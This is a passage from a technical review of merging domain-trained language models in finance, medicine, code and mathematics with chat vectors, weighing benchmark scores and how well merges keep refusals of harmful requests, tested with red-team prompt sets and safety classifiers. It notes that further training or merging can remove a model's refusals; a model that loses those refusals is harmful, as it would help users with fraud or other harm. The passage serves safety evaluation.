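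Hirano and Imajo (2024), in *The Construction of Instruction-tuned LLMs for Finance without Instruction Data*, added a chat vector to a model trained on Japanese financial text. Their base model was nekomata-14b, which the Japanese company rinna built on Alibaba's Qwen-14B. The chat vector came from rinna's instruction-tuned version, nekomata-14b-instruction.

The financial corpus had 370 million tokens, about an eighth the size of the Chinese corpus in the 2023 chat vector study. It included speeches and minutes from the Bank of Japan, company filings, glossaries and Wikipedia articles. Hirano and Imajo used another language model to rewrite some of this text as questions and answers. They trained on the corpus for five passes at a low learning rate, then added the chat vector at full strength. They call this step linear interpolation, but their formula is simple addition, base + d + c.

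They tested the merged model as an assistant on their own benchmark, pfmt-bench-fin-ja. It has 360 two-turn conversations about finance in 12 categories, and GPT-4o grades the answers out of ten. The table gives overall scores and scores for six of the categories.

| Category | Merged | Domain checkpoint | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 2.58 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Knowledge | 2.67 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 1.03 |
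| Reasoning | 4.15 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Trustworthiness | 4.35 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Ethics | 2.78 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.02 |
| Mathematics | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| Translation | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 2.68 |

The merged model did best in every category except translation, but the chat model, with an average score of 0.03, is a very weak baseline. Hirano and Imajo's Japanese paper on the benchmark (平野 and 今城, *金融分野に特化した複数ターン日本語生成ベンチマークの構築*) explains that a missing answer gets zero, as does an answer in the wrong language, except in translation. If the judge gives every other answer at least one point, then at least 97 per cent of the chat model's answers and at least 81 per cent of the domain checkpoint's got zero. For comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.04 in the benchmark paper, where the judge was the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

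The chat model scored 0.00 for translation on the benchmark, although rinna's model card shows it translating a Japanese paragraph into fluent English. A mismatch in the prompt format could explain this. The card uses the Alpaca format, which has separate headings for the instruction, the input and the response. The benchmark instead marks the turns of the user and the assistant, according to a copy of its documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *pfmt-bench-fin-ja* (2024). Hirano and Imajo do not report which format they gave the chat model. If they used the benchmark's format, the score of 0.03 mostly reflects the test set-up.

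The base model is a more useful comparison, and the merged model scored more than twice as high. It is still hard to tell what the chat vector contributed. The domain checkpoint and the chat model both scored far below the base model, but adding both sets of changes to the base produced a model that answered. Hirano and Imajo don't explain why. Running the chat model in its own format would have shown how much ability to answer it had to transfer.

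They attribute the merged model's poor translation to training only on Japanese text, both in rinna's instruction tuning and in their own pretraining. This explanation fits their own corpus but not rinna's, because the model card lists English instructions and several collections of paired Japanese and English sentences.

### Knowledge scores that depend on the prompt

Hirano and Imajo measured financial knowledge with a sentiment test and four sets of exam questions. With the default prompts, the average score was 0.4335 for the base model, 0.4716 for the domain checkpoint, 0.4910 for the chat model and 0.4939 for the merged model. The merged model's lead over the chat model is only 0.0029, which is less than the gain of about 0.005 from one more right answer on the shortest exam, which has 38 questions.

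The gain from continual pretraining also comes from few questions. The accuracies and standard errors imply that the exam for securities brokers has 57 questions. The base model got 26 right and the domain checkpoint got 32. Those six additional correct answers account for more than half of the checkpoint's gain in the average. The merged model got 27 right, five fewer than the checkpoint. On the 38 questions about securities analysis, the base model got 18 right, the domain checkpoint 20 and the merged model 22. Differences of a few questions could easily be due to chance.

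The ranking changes with the prompt. Hirano's *Japanese Language Model Financial Evaluation Harness* (2023), a leaderboard for the same five tests, reports each model's score with its best prompt. The domain checkpoint scores highest, at 52.74 out of 100, followed by the merged model at 51.12, the chat model at 50.91 and the base model at 50.46. Choosing the best prompt on the test questions themselves inflates every score, but it reduces the risk of mistaking trouble with the format for a lack of financial knowledge. On these figures, the merged model kept less than a third of the small gain from financial pretraining.

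### One answer about illegal trading

Hirano and Imajo came closest to testing safety with a single question, which asked the merged model how to make money through illegal trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The merged model replied that the law and the exchange's rules prohibit such trading, warned of penalties and confiscated profits, and recommended legal investments, while the chat model returned nothing.

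The merged model answered appropriately, but it is unclear why. The refusal may have come from the chat vector, or the warnings about insider trading and market manipulation may have come from the financial corpus. The paper does not include answers from the domain checkpoint or the base model, which would have helped to separate these possibilities.

The chat vector may also have carried little refusal behavior. Rinna's card for nekomata-14b-instruction lists general instructions with answers, plus language resources such as paired sentences and news articles, as training data. It lists no collection of refusals and no human preferences between answers. For a different chat model, youri-7b-chat, rinna did list Anthropic's HH RLHF data, in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. Following instructions and refusing harmful requests are separate abilities, and nekomata-14b-instruction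 may have learned only the first, in which case its chat vector could not restore refusals.

The merged model's ethics score of 2.78 is well above the base model's 1.02, but it does not show whether the model would refuse harmful requests. The benchmark paper defines the ethics category as moral dilemmas, standards of ethical judgement and decisions about justice and responsibility. These questions ask for guidance, so a model that refused to answer them would probably lose marks. The trustworthiness questions, on which the merged model scored 4.35, concern false information and reliable sources. A model could do well in both categories and still comply with harmful requests, such as explaining how to launder money.

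A proper safety test of this merge would need harmful prompts. It would also need a different reference model, because a chat model that usually returns nothing could have an almost perfect safe-response rate. Preferred Networks, where Hirano and Imajo work, published a smaller merge made from the 7-billion-parameter models, *pfnet/nekomata-7b-pfn-qfin-inst-merge*. On its model card, the company warns of objectionable answers and tells developers to do their own safety testing and tuning before they deploy the model.

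### Nearly independent vectors

Hirano and Imajo expected the merge to work because financial knowledge and instruction following would change the weights in unrelated directions. To check this, they calculated the cosine between the domain vector and the chat vector separately for each layer:

cosine = (d · c) / (‖d‖ ‖c‖)

The mean over all layers was 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.023 and a range of −0.104 to 0.206. Hirano and Imajo conclude that the two vectors are independent and that this is why the merge succeeded.

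The measurements support the first claim better than the second. Vectors with millions of entries usually have a cosine near zero unless something pushes them in the same direction, and the study includes no pair of overlapping vectors that merged badly. The cosine also doesn't reflect conflicts at individual weights, as in the four-weight example, or the length of each vector, which affects how much adding one disturbs the other. The domain vector in this merge may have been short, because the learning rate started at 0.0000005 and then fell.

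### A securities model merged back towards Llama 3 Instruct

Siriwardhana, McQuade and colleagues (2024), a team from the company Arcee, wanted a model that could answer questions about filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *Domain Adaptation of Llama3-70B-Instruct through Continual Pre-Training and Model Merging*, they started with a much stronger chat model, Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and continued its pretraining on the filings, mixed with a small amount of general text. They planned to use 70 billion tokens of filings but evaluated a checkpoint that had seen 20 billion.

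Domain training started from the chat model, so the domain checkpoint is base + c + e, where c is the change from chat training and e is the change from SEC training. In the text, the team describes a TIES merge of this checkpoint with the original Instruct model, using Llama-3-70B as the base. The two vectors entering the merge would then be c + e and c. Where entries of both vectors survive trimming with the same sign, their equal-weight average is c + e/2, so the merge halves the SEC changes there and keeps the chat changes at full strength.

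The printed merge settings do not match that description. They list Llama-3-70B as the base and the SEC checkpoint as the only model to merge, and they omit the Instruct model. The density is 0.75. The weights rise from 0.25 in the first layers to 0.5 in the middle, then fall at the end to 0.25, or to zero in the attention layers. Run as printed, the recipe would drop the smallest quarter of the SEC checkpoint's changes and add nothing from a second model. An entry may be missing, but without it readers cannot work out the merge ratio.

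The SEC training lowered the model's scores on all four general benchmarks. Scores fell most on AGIEval, a set of questions from human exams, and on GPT4All, a group of seven tests of reading, science and common sense. They fell less on BIG-bench, a broad collection of tasks, and on TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions. Siriwardhana and colleagues report that the merge recovered much of the loss on all four, but they present these results only as charts, so the size of the recovery is uncertain.

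After the SEC training, however, the model's perplexity fell on all five collections of general text tested, which covered code, mathematics, research papers, web pages and Wikipedia. The team takes this as evidence that the model kept its general knowledge while losing some of its capabilities. But the SEC training may have lowered perplexity partly by reversing the chat training, as may have happened when Llama 2 chat was pretrained further on Chinese text. If so, the model may also have become less likely to refuse harmful requests.

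The financial results were mixed:

- Perplexity on SEC text fell with the training. It rose slightly after the merge but stayed below the original chat model's.
- On ConvFinQA, a test of calculations from financial reports in a conversation, the score rose after training and again after the merge.
- On TAT-QA, which combines tables with text, it improved clearly only after the merge.
- In sorting financial statements into premises and claims, the SEC checkpoint was close to perfect. The merged model lost some of that accuracy but stayed well above the chat model.
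- Scores for summarising financial text hardly changed.

The merged model thus lost some of what the SEC training had taught but improved on tasks that need reading and calculation. Siriwardhana and colleagues also write that merging restored chat abilities, but they infer this from exam-style scores and perplexity and did not test conversation separately. None of their benchmarks contains harmful requests. TruthfulQA, which is sometimes grouped with safety tests, measures whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and a model that avoids them can still help with fraud. As next steps, they propose fine-tuning and preference training after the merge.

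### Three experts and nine settings

Each of these merges used only one setting, so they cannot show how the result changes with the merge ratio. Ueda and colleagues varied the settings, but they merged no chat model, so the chat coefficient b in the general formula is zero in all their merges. They used three models that other groups had made from Llama-3-8B by continual pretraining on finance, mathematics and Japanese.

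Ueda and colleagues merged the models in three stages. They first merged each expert with the base model, which for task arithmetic means multiplying the expert's domain vector by a number below 1. They then merged the two best results, and finally added the remaining one. At every stage they tried settings from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and kept the best. The setting was the merge coefficient for task arithmetic and the density for TIES and DARE-TIES.

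The table shows the average score on the 18 financial tasks, with the best setting in brackets. Before merging, the base model scored 24.88, the finance expert 35.89, the mathematics expert 23.85 and the Japanese expert 25.29.

| Merge | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base and finance | 36.50 (0.7) | 35.72 (0.3) | 34.49 (0.8) |
| Base and mathematics | 27.43 (0.6) | 26.49 (0.3) | 25.15 (0.9) |
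| Base and Japanese | 26.00 (0.8) | 26.16 (0.4) | 25.61 (0.9) |
| Best two | 38.92 (0.8) | 38.39 (0.2) | 33.78 (0.9) |
| All three | 37.82 (0.8) | 31.56 (0.9) | 24.86 (0.9) |

The best pair of experts to merge was finance and mathematics with task arithmetic and TIES, and finance and Japanese with DARE-TIES. The finance and mathematics merges beat the finance expert by about three points with task arithmetic and two and a half with TIES. Most of the gain came on long or complex calculations. The choice of tests partly explains the finance expert's large lead over the other two experts, since five of the eight datasets follow an evaluation designed by the finance expert's own developers.

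Merging with the base clearly improved mathematics scores, with the merged model outscoring both of its sources. In finance, task arithmetic raised the average by only 0.61 points over the expert. Compared with the better source on each task, the merged model scored 0.11 points higher on average, about the same as the typical variation between random seeds. Ueda and colleagues chose the best of nine settings using the same tasks on which they reported scores, so the small gains are probably slightly overstated.

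### Why task arithmetic was more sensitive

Task arithmetic had the highest score in four of the five rows, but its results varied more with the setting. Ueda and colleagues conclude that it offers larger gains at greater risk and that TIES is more robust. This contrast is partly due to what they varied. Moving the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.9 takes the model from almost the base to almost the expert. In finance, the base and the expert score 11 points apart, so most settings far from the best one were bound to score badly.

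Changing the density has a milder effect. TIES drops the smallest changes first, so keeping 30 per cent of the entries preserves much of the total change. When the other model is the base itself, there is no second set of changes to conflict in sign, so TIES only trims. The finance expert lost only 0.17 points when TIES kept 30 per cent of its changes. The sweep did not vary TIES's scaling coefficient λ, and doing so might have made TIES look as sensitive as task arithmetic.

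The same difference may explain the higher peaks. A coefficient of 0.7 shrinks every change, including the largest, whereas trimming leaves the largest changes untouched. If continual pretraining has moved some weights too far for general use, only the coefficient can move them partway back. Ueda and colleagues did not test this explanation.

DARE-TIES rarely helped and often hurt performance at low densities. DARE's variance formula implies that keeping 10 per cent of the changes adds 81 times as much random variance as keeping 90 per cent. The experts' changes were also large. The mathematics and Japanese experts' weights had cosines of 0.979 and 0.987 with the base model's, compared with 0.997 to 0.999 for three fine-tuned Llama 2 models. In four of the five merges, DARE-TIES did best at 0.9, the highest density tested, so dropping no changes at random might have been better still.

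Adding a third expert to the merge also contradicts the claim that TIES is robust, although TIES was robust to changes in its own setting. With the third expert, task arithmetic lost 1.10 points, TIES lost 6.83 and DARE-TIES lost 8.92, which left DARE-TIES marginally below the untouched base model. Merges of closer models tended to improve more on the average of their sources, but closeness did not predict whether a merge would beat the better source.

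Merging corrected some answers and introduced errors in others. One task asked for the growth in a company's revenue from 1,114 million dollars to a hypothetical 2,000 million. The mathematics model correctly answered 79.5 per cent, but the merged finance and mathematics model unnecessarily rescaled the first figure and answered 0.81 per cent. On another question, about a change in the value of investments, the merged model was right and both of its source models were wrong. Merging could likewise remove refusals while raising the finance score, and only testing with harmful prompts would reveal this.

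The finance coefficient of 0.7 is the most useful result in the sweep for restoring refusals, because a developer can weaken the domain vector by 30 per cent without lowering the average on financial tasks, at least for this expert. Adding a full chat vector would then give base + 0.7·d + c, the same form that *Enemray* uses for Hassaniya Arabic. Llama-3-8B has an official chat model that could supply the chat vector, but Ueda and colleagues did not include it and evaluated only financial tasks.

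## MergeAlign: adding domain and chat vectors in medicine and finance

MergeAlign adds a chat vector to a domain checkpoint without scaling the vector down. Its developers measured harmful answers and domain skill on the same merged models. Thakkar, More and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025) added experiments on code and mathematics and more comparisons with preference training in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*.

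### Two experts and one chat model

The merged model is base + d + c, the formula that Huang and colleagues used for Chinese. The 2024 version describes a linear interpolation with weights α and β but sets both to 1, which gives the same sum. The base model is Llama-3-8B, released in 2024, and the chat vector comes from Meta's chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A merge takes three to four minutes on a single graphics processor.

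Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) built the two domain checkpoints, medicine-Llama-3-8B and finance-Llama-3-8B, in *Instruction Pre-Training*. They continued pretraining Llama-3-8B on medical research abstracts from PubMed for the first and on financial news for the second. The training data paired each text with about five tasks and answers that another language model had written for it. They also mixed in general instructions with answers. Both checkpoints could therefore follow instructions before any merge, unlike one trained only on raw text.

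Those general instructions explain much of the experts' improvement. When Cheng, Gu and colleagues trained on them without any domain text, the medical average rose from 53.6 to 58.6, compared with 61.3 for the full mixture. The finance average rose from 70.1 to 73.3, compared with 74.7. In both fields, the general instructions alone produced about two-thirds of the full mixture's gain. The domain tests evidently reward skill with the form of a task as well as specialist knowledge, and a chat vector can supply that skill.

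### Harmful answers on two tests

Thakkar and colleagues used two sets of harmful prompts. The first has 659 prompts from HH red-team, a collection of people's attempts to draw harmful answers from Anthropic's models. The second has 3,021 prompts from the test set of BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers in which humans labelled the answers for safety. A classifier called MD-Judge labelled the tested models' answers to the first set, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 labelled their answers to the second. The table gives the percentage of answers labelled safe.

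| Model | Medicine: HH red-team | Medicine: BeaverTails | Finance: HH red-team | Finance: BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.61 | 70.87 | 22.61 | 70.87 |
| Chat model | 98.78 | 99.30 | 98.78 | 99.30 |
| Domain checkpoint | 29.74 | 67.80 | 52.95 | 79.70 |
| MergeAlign | 98.33 | 99.67 | 97.87 | 99.70 |
| SLERP | 92.26 | 95.46 | 92.41 | 96.25 |

The medical expert gave safe answers to 29.74 per cent of the HH prompts, and the merged model to 98.33 per cent. Merging reduced the number of unsafe answers from 463 to 11, compared with 8 for the chat model. On BeaverTails, the merged medical model gave about 10 unsafe answers and the chat model about 21. These differences between the merged and chat models are too small to show which is safer, but adding the full chat vector clearly restored nearly all of the chat model's safety on these prompts.

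One BeaverTails prompt is about how to make a walkway slippery. The domain checkpoint generated several methods, whereas the merged model generated a warning that people could slip and fall, along with advice against doing it.

Neither set tests for false refusals. The merged models' domain scores show that they do not refuse everything, but examination questions rarely sound dangerous, so the scores reveal little about whether the models refuse harmless questions that do. The MergeAlign team did not report results on role-play prompts, which greatly raised the unsafe rate in Huang and colleagues' Chinese models. The MergeAlign team plans to test the merged models on harmful requests specific to each domain.

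### A base model that scores 70.87 per cent

Llama Guard 3 labelled 70.87 per cent of the base model's BeaverTails answers safe, even though the model has had no chat training. MD-Judge labelled only 22.61 per cent of its answers to the HH prompts safe. The different prompts are unlikely to explain all of this gap, because *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took its questions largely from the HH red-team collection.

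Part of the explanation may be that a base model often fails to answer. It can repeat the question, add more questions or wander off the subject, and a harmful-content classifier will rate this output safe. In the first release of data from Ji and colleagues, human labellers judged only 42.68 per cent of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, to be safe. Alpaca gives usable answers more often than a base model does, so it has more chances to give harmful ones.

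Llama Guard 3 also misses many harmful answers. In *RealGuard* (2026), it caught 53.56 per cent of the harmful answers over five tests. The same paper reports an F1 score on BeaverTails answers of 67.66 for Llama Guard 3 and more than 86 for two newer classifiers. (F1 combines the share of harmful answers that a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.) *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports almost the same score for Llama Guard 3, 67.7, and 85.4 for Qwen3Guard in its looser setting.

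As a rough correction, suppose that Llama Guard 3 caught 53.56 per cent of the base model's harmful answers and never flagged a safe one. It flagged 29.13 per cent of all the answers, so about 54 per cent would have been harmful and about 46 per cent safe. Under the same assumptions, the merged medical model's 10 flagged answers out of 3,021 would imply about 19 harmful ones. The base model was probably much less safe than its BeaverTails score suggests, and the improvement from merging was probably larger. However, Llama Guard 3 may miss a different share of the merged model's harmful answers, especially if they are polite or hedged.

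MD-Judge seems to be the stricter classifier here. *SALAD-Bench* (2024), which introduced MD-Judge, reports that it beat the original Llama Guard by at least 20 per cent on two outside tests, but that comparison predates Llama Guard 3. Running both classifiers on both sets of answers would have separated the effect of the prompts from that of the classifier.

The test is also less varied than its number of BeaverTails prompts suggests. The first release has 30,207 question-answer pairs but only 7,774 different questions, most with three answers. The test set of 3,021 is a tenth of the pairs, and *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025) uses a set of the same size to test classifiers on answers. If Thakkar and colleagues took one prompt from each pair, some questions appeared more than once.

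The medical expert scored seven points higher than the base model on HH but three points lower on BeaverTails, so the measured effect of medical training depends on the test. The finance expert scored higher than the base model on both, by 30 points on HH, although its developers report no safety training. Both experts were trained partly on general instructions, so those alone do not explain why the finance expert did better. Short or off-topic answers could have raised its score without any refusals. Both experts started from the base model, so neither had refusal behavior that domain training could remove.

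### Domain averages and the losses behind them

After the merge, the medical average fell from 61.37 to 61.33 and the finance average from 74.47 to 74.07. Scores on individual tests changed much more.

| Test | Task | Base model | Domain checkpoint | Chat model | MergeAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | Questions about research abstracts | 59.80 | 68.90 | 63.50 | 66.40 |
| RCT | Role of each sentence in a trial abstract | 73.60 | 73.50 | 70.05 | 70.70 |
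| USMLE | Medical licensing questions | 30.53 | 37.94 | 39.35 | 37.62 |
| ChemProt | Relations between chemicals and proteins | 28.00 | 47.20 | 43.20 | 48.00 |
| MQP | Whether two medical questions match | 66.06 | 79.34 | 74.27 | 83.93 |
| **Medical average** | | 51.59 | 61.37 | 58.07 | 61.33 |
| FPB | Sentiment of financial sentences | 63.19 | 65.56 | 71.03 | 74.32 |
| FiQA SA | Sentiment of financial posts and headlines | 77.55 | 81.70 | 79.14 | 83.19 |
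| Headline | Facts stated in commodity headlines | 81.09 | 87.12 | 84.31 | 87.08 |
| ConvFinQA | Calculations in a conversation | 50.00 | 74.42 | 61.87 | 67.58 |
| NER | Names in financial text | 72.75 | 63.56 | 57.85 | 58.19 |
| **Finance average** | | 68.91 | 74.47 | 70.84 | 74.07 |

In finance, the merged model lost 6.84 points on ConvFinQA and 5.37 on NER. The average hardly moved because a gain of 8.76 points on FPB, a sentiment test, offset most of these losses. A bank that wanted the model to calculate from company reports would still find it noticeably worse.

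The ConvFinQA loss is more serious than the NER loss. Cheng, Gu and colleagues warn that the NER test may be unreliable, partly because the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored below the 8-billion-parameter one. The base model also beats every other model in the table on NER, so financial training had produced no gain for the merge to preserve. On ConvFinQA, financial training had added more than 24 points, and the merged model kept about 72 per cent of that gain. When Siriwardhana and colleagues merged their securities model with its chat model, the ConvFinQA score rose instead, but their securities model was much larger and had been trained from the chat model.

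The merged model's medical average also combines losses of 2.5 points on PubMedQA and 2.8 on RCT with a gain of 4.59 on MQP. The merged model scored higher than both of its source models on MQP and FPB. The chat model's general language ability may have helped, since neither test requires much specialist knowledge. MQP involves judging whether two questions match, and FPB involves judging whether a sentence sounds positive.

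USMLE comes closest to testing medical knowledge, and the chat model scored higher on it than the medical expert (39.35 versus 37.94). The expert's apparent gain of about seven points over the base model is also doubtful. Thakkar and colleagues measured 30.53 for the base model, but Cheng, Gu and colleagues measured 40.6 for the same model and 38.0 for their expert, so by their figures medical training slightly lowered the score. The merged model's score of 37.62 provides little evidence about whether merging preserves medical knowledge, because medical training did not clearly improve USMLE scores.

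The chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had no special medical training, but its average score was more than halfway from the base model's to the medical expert's, whichever team's base score one uses. The merged models beat the chat model by 3.26 points in medicine and 3.23 in finance. These gains over using the chat model unchanged are considerably smaller than the merged models' safety gain over the experts.

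### Coefficients below one

Thakkar and colleagues also tried values of α and β below 1, but these hurt performance, and setting both to 1 worked best. They present these results in a chart, without a table. They did not test any value above 1, so a stronger chat or domain vector might improve one of the scores.

They suggest that full-strength addition causes less interference and that weighting the vectors might alter critical parameters more. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, because smaller coefficients change every weight less. A simpler explanation is that half a chat vector gives only part of the chat behaviour, as happened with Chinese-LLaMA in Huang and colleagues' tests. The finance expert studied by Ueda and colleagues did slightly better with a coefficient of 0.7 than at full strength, but that merge used a different expert and no chat vector.

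MergeAlign and SLERP differ in how strongly they apply the domain and chat vectors. MergeAlign's coefficients sum to 2, while SLERP's sum to about 1 when the angle between the two models is small, because SLERP is then nearly a linear merge. Thakkar and colleagues draw a different distinction. They say that SLERP interpolates all the parameters and MergeAlign only the vectors, and they suggest that SLERP therefore causes more interference. This distinction is less clear, because adding two vectors to the base also changes all the parameters.

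They tried three SLERP weightings. The first gives the expert a weight of 0.7 and the chat model 0.3 at every layer, and the second swaps those weights. The third, gradient SLERP, varies the weights by layer. The expert's weight rises from 0 at the first layer to 1 in the middle of the network, then falls back to 0 at the last layer, and the chat model's weight is 1 minus the expert's.

| Weighting | Medicine: domain | Medicine: safety | Finance: domain | Finance: safety |
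|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat 0.7, expert 0.3 | 61.67 | 88.52 | 74.33 | 76.99 |
| Chat 0.3, expert 0.7 | 62.14 | 79.42 | 73.24 | 76.15 |
| Gradient SLERP | 62.20 | 92.26 | 73.24 | 82.83 |

The medical safety score for gradient SLERP, 92.26, is identical to its HH red-team score, so the safety columns probably report that test. The finance safety score for gradient SLERP is 82.83, which is inconsistent with the main safety results of 92.41 on HH and 96.25 on BeaverTails. The same mismatch appears in the 2024 and 2025 versions. The team writes that SLERP falls about 10 per cent short of MergeAlign on safety, which would fit an average of the six-point gap in medicine and a fifteen-point gap in finance based on 82.83. In the main results, the gap is between three and six points. It is unclear from the paper which finance figure is correct, so the finance weightings are a poor basis for choosing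 a setting.

The medical figures suggest that the size of the chat coefficient matters more than the merge ratio. If SLERP is treated as a linear merge, a chat coefficient of 0.3 gave a safe-response rate of 79.42 per cent, and 0.7 gave 88.52. MergeAlign, which gives both vectors a coefficient of 1, reached 98.33. The merge at 0.7 chat and 0.3 domain was less safe than MergeAlign, even though it favours the chat side by more than 2 to 1. Adding the full domain vector lowered the chat model's safe-response rate by only 0.45 points, so in this pair of models, weakening the chat vector harmed refusals far more than adding the medical changes did.

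The chat vector's effect on safety may also depend on which layers it is added to. Gradient SLERP gives the chat model an average weight of 0.5, compared with 0.7 in the uniform merge, but its medical safety score was almost four points higher. It keeps the chat model's first and last layers unchanged and takes the middle layers from the expert. The outer layers may therefore contribute strongly to refusals, though one medical pair is weak evidence for this.

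### Distances between the models

Thakkar and colleagues measured how far the merged medical model's weights were from those of its two source models. The distances were about equal, which the researchers suggest might explain the merged model's balance of knowledge and safety.

The formula gives the distances another meaning:

merged − domain checkpoint = (base + d + c) − (base + d) = c

merged − chat model = (base + d + c) − (base + c) = d

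The distance to the expert is thus the length of the chat vector, and the distance to the chat model is the length of the domain vector. Equal distances mean that the two vectors have about the same length. This can also be true of vectors that merge badly, so the equal distances cannot by themselves explain the safety score.

Medical training did not move the weights much further than chat training did, which helps explain why simple addition was a reasonable choice for this pair. If it had, the domain changes would have been larger at most weights where the two vectors conflict. Developers working with a more heavily trained expert could compare the lengths of the two vectors before assuming that coefficients of 1 and 1 will work.

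### Preference training on 7,000 comparisons

The usual alternative to merging is to train the expert on human preferences. Thakkar and colleagues tried two methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as a reference. ORPO combines fine-tuning on the preferred answers with a penalty on the rejected ones and needs no reference copy.

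They trained for three passes over 7,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. To save memory, they trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA) and left the original weights fixed.

| Model | Medicine: domain | Medicine: HH red-team | Medicine: BeaverTails | Finance: domain | Finance: HH red-team | Finance: BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain checkpoint | 61.37 | 29.74 | 67.80 | 74.47 | 52.95 | 79.70 |
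| DPO with LoRA | 59.45 | 39.60 | 68.52 | 70.42 | 35.05 | 68.48 |
| ORPO with LoRA | 59.75 | 45.82 | 81.46 | 74.14 | 49.62 | 83.74 |
| MergeAlign | 61.33 | 98.33 | 99.67 | 74.07 | 97.87 | 99.70 |

ORPO made the medical expert safer by about 15 points on average and lowered its domain score by 1.62 points. It raised the finance expert's safety score by four points on BeaverTails but lowered it by three on HH. DPO made the finance expert less safe on both tests, by almost 18 points on HH, and lowered its domain score by four points. Safety may have fallen because training made the expert more willing to answer, since some of the HH-RLHF comparisons favor helpfulness.

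The finance results do not support the team's statement that preference training reduced domain performance more than merging did. ORPO averaged 74.14 in finance, slightly above MergeAlign's 74.07, and scored higher on NER and on ConvFinQA (72.28 compared with 67.58). This light preference training preserved more of the expert model's skill at financial calculation, but it left about half of the answers to the HH prompts unsafe.

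Two further runs on the medical expert show that the first comparison used a weak version of preference training. Applying ORPO to all the weights instead of an adapter raised the BeaverTails score from 81.46 to 89.55 but lowered the domain average from 59.75 to 58.58. Replacing HH-RLHF with Safe-RLHF, whose answers are more informative for both safe and unsafe prompts, raised BeaverTails to 86.13 and the domain average to 60.29. The team did not report a run that trained all the weights on Safe-RLHF, but they acknowledge that more computing power, a wider search for settings and better data could improve these results.

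Even so, both runs scored well below the merged model's 99.67. The merged model benefits from all of Meta's chat training, while the alternative's preference training used 7,000 examples, so the comparison is a poor test of preference training as a technique. But it is the relevant one for a small team that must choose between training on a few thousand preference pairs and merging with an existing chat model, and merging gives clearly better safety scores.

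In *AlignMerge*, a later paper, Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025) report better results than a baseline called MergeAlign. However, they attribute that baseline to a different team and describe a different method, which uses synthetic safety data during merging. Their comparison is therefore not evidence for or against adding domain and chat vectors.

### Code kept its skill and mathematics did not

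The 2025 version extends the method to Qwen2.5, a model family Alibaba released in 2024. The chat model was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct, and the experts were Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math of the same size. Thakkar and colleagues tested programming with MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and mathematics with MATH, a set of competition problems.

The merged code model became safer with little effect on its programming ability. The merged mathematics model got worse at both mathematics and safety, even though it contained a chat vector at full strength. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematics depends on core reasoning abilities that are especially sensitive to changes in the weights. The drop in ConvFinQA performance is consistent with this explanation, since that test also requires several steps of calculation.

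Their explanation accounts for the drop in mathematics better than the drop in safety. If the problem were only that reasoning is fragile, the chat vector should still have made the model refuse more often. The fall in both scores suggests that the two vectors interfered with each other, perhaps because the mathematics vector was much longer or conflicted with the chat vector at many weights. The team did not report the distances between the Qwen models, which would have let readers check whether the mathematics vector was longer.

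They then applied DARE with a drop rate of 50 per cent before adding the vectors. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this merge did better than plain MergeAlign in both mathematics and safety, but the method still did not work for mathematics.

DARE's random dropping of changes could explain a partial recovery. If each vector independently loses half of its changes, both changes survive at only a quarter of the weights, one survives at half, and neither survives at the remaining quarter. Fewer weights then receive two conflicting changes. The random dropping also adds noise, so repeating the merge with different draws would show how much of the improvement was due to chance.

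All the models tested have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Thakkar and colleagues caution that the findings might vary with scale. They also list their choice of aligned model as a limitation. For medicine and finance they used only Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored almost perfectly on both safety tests, so its chat vector could transfer strong refusal behavior. They have not tested an aligned model with weaker refusals or one aligned by a small team using public data. The choice of expert model also matters, since the results were different with OpenBioLLM, another medical model built on Llama 3.

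## Searching for merge coefficients when the domain expert is unsafe

MergeAlign gives the domain and chat vectors fixed coefficients of 1. A developer can instead use a program to search for coefficients, scoring each candidate merge on both harmful prompts and domain questions. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) built such a search after finding that ordinary merges of an aligned chat model with an unsafe expert often refused fewer harmful prompts.

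### Two pairs of models

Most of the experiments used two pairs of models. The medical pair combined the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which also supplied MergeAlign's chat vector, with the expert OpenBioLLM-8B. The other pair combined the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct with MAmmoTH2-7B, an expert in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).

Hammoud and colleagues tested safety with 1,733 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails test set and used Llama Guard 2 to label the answers. Thakkar and colleagues used 3,021 prompts from the same source. The smaller number is 57 per cent of the larger, which matches the share of answers in the first BeaverTails release that human labellers judged unsafe. Hammoud and colleagues therefore probably kept only the prompts whose recorded answers were unsafe, which would make their test somewhat harder. Like the MergeAlign team, they did not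 measure false refusals.

The biology score averages nine multiple-choice sets: MedMCQA, USMLE, PubMedQA and six medical and biological subjects from MMLU. The STEM score comes from MMLU's STEM subjects. In both fields, the expert scored only about three points higher than its chat model. The safety gaps were much larger, at 49.6 points in the medical pair and 26.7 in the STEM pair. Merging could therefore improve the chat model's specialist accuracy only slightly, but could remove many of its refusals.

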